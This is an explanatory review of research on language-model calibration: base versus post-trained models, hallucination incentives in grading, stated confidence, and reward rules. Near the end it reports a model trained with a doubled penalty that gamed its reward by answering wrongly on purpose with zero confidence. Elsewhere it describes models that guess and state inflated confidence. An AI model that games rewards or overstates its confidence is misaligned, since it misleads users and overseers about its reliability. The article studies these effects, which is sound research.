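- **Token probability** is the probability that the softmax gives to the tokens of the answer. For a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so this matches an image classifier's confidence.
- **Agreement** is the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. If the model answers 50 times and 35 of the answers amount to "Canberra", however they phrase it, the confidence is 70%.
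- **P(True)** is the probability of the word "true" when we show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct.
- **Stated confidence** is a percentage, or a phrase such as "somewhat high", that the model writes about its answer.

These numbers can disagree. A stated percentage is just more text, and nothing forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

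Training with cross-entropy pushes a model to predict true frequencies as long as it can't fit every label exactly. A base model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and the text usually contains far more information than the model can store. The model therefore rarely fits every token exactly, and wrong or unpredictable tokens keep limiting its confidence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) also point to a difference in training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while people who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue even as the test loss gets worse.

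In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a short calculation to show why a model trained to a low loss should be calibrated in a weak sense. They take the group of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale the probabilities of all texts to sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for the group minus the group's true share of text. If the model gives the group 80% and only 70% of real text belongs to it, the derivative is 0.1, so lowering s slightly would lower the loss. If training can make such a simple adjustment, it should already have done so, leaving the model's total probability for the group close to the true share.

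The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities base models assigned to the answer letters were often well calibrated, and more so in larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that the model was well calibrated on questions with options A to D before reinforcement learning, and much less so afterward.

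### Calibration of meanings

Multiple choice is a convenient special case. A model can phrase the same answer to an open question in many ways, and pre-training never requires it to assign probabilities to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless predict that agreement among sampled answers should be calibrated in base models, under one condition.

Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that answer a bit less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed.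 They only partly prove these later steps, so the full mechanism is a conjecture.

It leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with other objectives, such as reinforcement learning, may be miscalibrated. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because a model that has to work out a solution can't predict its answer in advance.

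They tested this in over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models, with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Each model saw five worked examples, then answered each trivia or mathematics question 50 times. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and neither size nor accuracy made a noticeable difference. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

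Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority or plurality of solutions reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers, the confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is correct.

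The condition that a model can predict its own answers can be tested without knowing the correct ones. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's own answers immediately. Where the adapters did this well, the models were also better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the calibration results alone.

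Calibration on short answers doesn't extend to long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the average uncertainty of models over text they had generated with their loss on human text. The two should be equal, but in base models the uncertainty was higher and grew as the text got longer. Models are trained to continue human text but continue their own when generating, so an odd token makes the next one harder to predict. Larger models were barely better calibrated on ordinary prose. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty but raised the loss on human text, and in the largest models the uncertainty ended up too low.

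### What post-training changes

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. Preference training follows, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

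In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured several kinds of confidence in the same six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the base and post-trained versions of each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the six models.

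| Kind of confidence | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each letter | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Stated phrase | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Post-training itself caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the template added a little. But the base models' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, so the claim that base models are calibrated applies to their probabilities and not to the confidence they express in writing. The calibration errors for stated confidence are high partly because the test made the models rate all four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that rates everything at 90% has an ECE of 65%.

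The models were also more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than in the user's. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated phrases. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining, though the base models are still better calibrated.

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions to test the Olmo2 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Calibration was worse after every kind of post-training than in the base model. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which can exceed the probability of the whole answer. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.75, but the model would produce that answer only half the time.

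The base model can help correct this overconfidence. Tan, Yang and colleagues had the Olmo2 base model score the answers of its post-trained version, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia from 21.2% to 2.7%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 2.9%, but requires questions with known answers. On a harder set of questions, the base model's scores still had an ECE of 23%.

### Rewards that concentrate probability

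Cross-entropy and a reward for correct answers lead to different probabilities. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, the model's best answer is right 60% of the time and its second-best answer is right otherwise. If it gives the best answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

which keeps rising until q = 1. Cross-entropy would be lowest at q = 0.6. A model that maximizes the reward always gives the same answer, so both its token probability and its agreement are 100%, while its accuracy is 60%.

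Preference training can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which stand in for human judges, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect to "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates its probability on preferred responses and assigns little to others that may also be right.

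If the training objective causes the miscalibration, supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less than the later stages do. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in three versions of one Mistral model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data with different methods, and reports that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

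*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. It also found that before reinforcement learning, the model typically gave its final answer a probability close to 1 once it had written out its reasoning. Rewarding correctness can only reinforce solutions that the model samples, so there are almost no solutions with less confident answers to reinforce.

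But the Olmo2 checkpoints show that supervised fine-tuning is not always harmless. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that in TÜLU 3, another openly documented family, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident from 0.28% to 1.16%. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so a change in length can't explain the increase. One possible reason is that fine-tuning matches the model's probabilities to a new and much smaller set of texts, which contains little information about how often the model is right about trivia. The training objective seems to explain much of the difference between stages, but not all of the damage to calibration.

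Overconfident scores can still help choose among several solutions, because they only have to rank right solutions above wrong ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on mathematical reasoning and found that reinforcement learning gave the most reliable score for choosing among complete solutions. A version of this score that accounted for the position in the reasoning beat majority voting by 6.1 points.

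### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation for confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first part shows why a calibrated base model must produce some errors even if its training text contains none. Suppose we use the model to classify statements as valid or false. Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of valid ones. We classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Half of the test statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false, each equally likely to be drawn.

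1. If we wrongly accept a share a of the false statements, each has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least a.
2. If we wrongly reject a share r of the valid text, a calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability of about r. The valid statements there can account for at most V/E of it, and the rest belongs to false statements.
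3. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate of at least about a + r − V/E. The sorting error is (a + r)/2, so the rate is at least twice the sorting error, minus V/E and any miscalibration.

A model can only memorize people's birthdays, because no method can tell whether a birthday is correct if it has never encountered that person's birthday. On such facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share matters because a method due to Alan Turing uses it to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data.

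These errors are not a sign of overconfidence, because a calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over the whole year, so any date it generates has a probability well under 1%.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. Under this grading, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers select models by these scores, so they favor models that guess.

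This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why their probabilities are too high. A model could guess on every question and still correctly give each guess a 5% chance of being right. The concentration of probability explains why the probabilities are too high, but it applies equally to questions the model answers well. The two explanations are compatible, since both start from a score that depends only on whether the answer is right.

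In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The instructions might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

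They tried such rules on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so never answering would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident.

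### Fine-tuning on new facts

Post-training can also cause errors by teaching a model new facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions that it could have answered from its earlier training.

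Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations falling and then rising during such training. Accuracy similarly peaks early in image classifiers trained on partly random labels. The language model may improve at first because it learns how to answer questions from stored knowledge. One plausible explanation for the later errors is that each new fact trains the model to give an answer for which it has no support. Stopping training early should help here too.

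Fine-tuning a model on facts it already has may make it overconfident. Tan, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that attributes some of the overconfidence after fine-tuning to overlap between the fine-tuning and pre-training data.

### Stated confidence and guessing in recent models

Most users can't see a commercial model's probabilities, so they see only the confidence it states in its answer. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to answer three kinds of question and state their confidence in each answer. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, which newer versions have since replaced. On multiple-choice medical questions, ECE ranged from 3% to 14%. On SimpleQA, it ranged from 49% to 84%, because the models answered at most a third of the questions correctly but usually stated high confidence.

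For five of the models, Wu and colleagues corrected the stated confidences with a rising curve fitted to held-out answers. The ECE fell from between 60% and 90% to between 1.5% and 6%. Judging by their own score, BAS, the correction mostly replaced high numbers with low ones and added little information about which answers were right. BAS gives s points for a correct answer with confidence s, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, so a model that always states zero confidence scores 0. After correction, Llama 3.3 scored 0.024. It was right 19.4% of the time, and stating 19.4% for every answer would score about 0.020.

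Asking the models to list three candidate answers with a probability for each also helped. BAS rose for all five models, from −2.97 to −0.25 for Llama, and accuracy hardly changed.

Models also differ in how often they guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, although it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

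We can measure this with a guessing rate, which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't take the model's confidence into account. A model that answers every question, is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence has a guessing rate of 100% and an ECE of zero. Another model might answer 50 of 100 questions with 99% confidence, get 40 right and abstain on the rest. Its guessing rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%, but it is overconfident by 19 points on the questions it answers. The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini therefore shows how readily each one abstains, but not which one's confidence is more reliable.

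### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If a reward for correct answers leaves confidence unchecked, an obvious remedy is to reward the confidence too. One widely used rule gives a response the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model gains by stating its true chance of success, and also by raising that chance.

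The relative weight of the two terms matters. If we double the penalty, the best average reward for trying to answer correctly becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward on these hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. To answer the questions, the model had to combine information from several documents, some of which the researchers had removed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

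| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and single penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The double penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Models trained this way sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The single penalty barely reduced accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, it left the model well calibrated, while rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence of any non-exploitable rule tested.

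Even with a sound reward rule, a model being trained to state its confidence learns only from the confidences it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidences from three reasoning models before any such training. Fewer than 5% were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a response in proportion to how often the model produces it, so a confidence of 20% that almost never appears receives almost no training signal.

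In the experiment with the reward above, the ECE fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its confidence had mainly moved between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of supervised fine-tuning first, using examples spread evenly over low and high confidence. The target confidence for each response is halfway between its own correctness and the model's success rate on that question. This step improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with five reinforcement learning methods.

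*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates those two targets by having the model estimate its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and training compares that estimate with its success rate over many attempts. After answering, it estimates whether this particular answer is right. On a mathematics benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had about half the ECE of the best method that uses only one estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.
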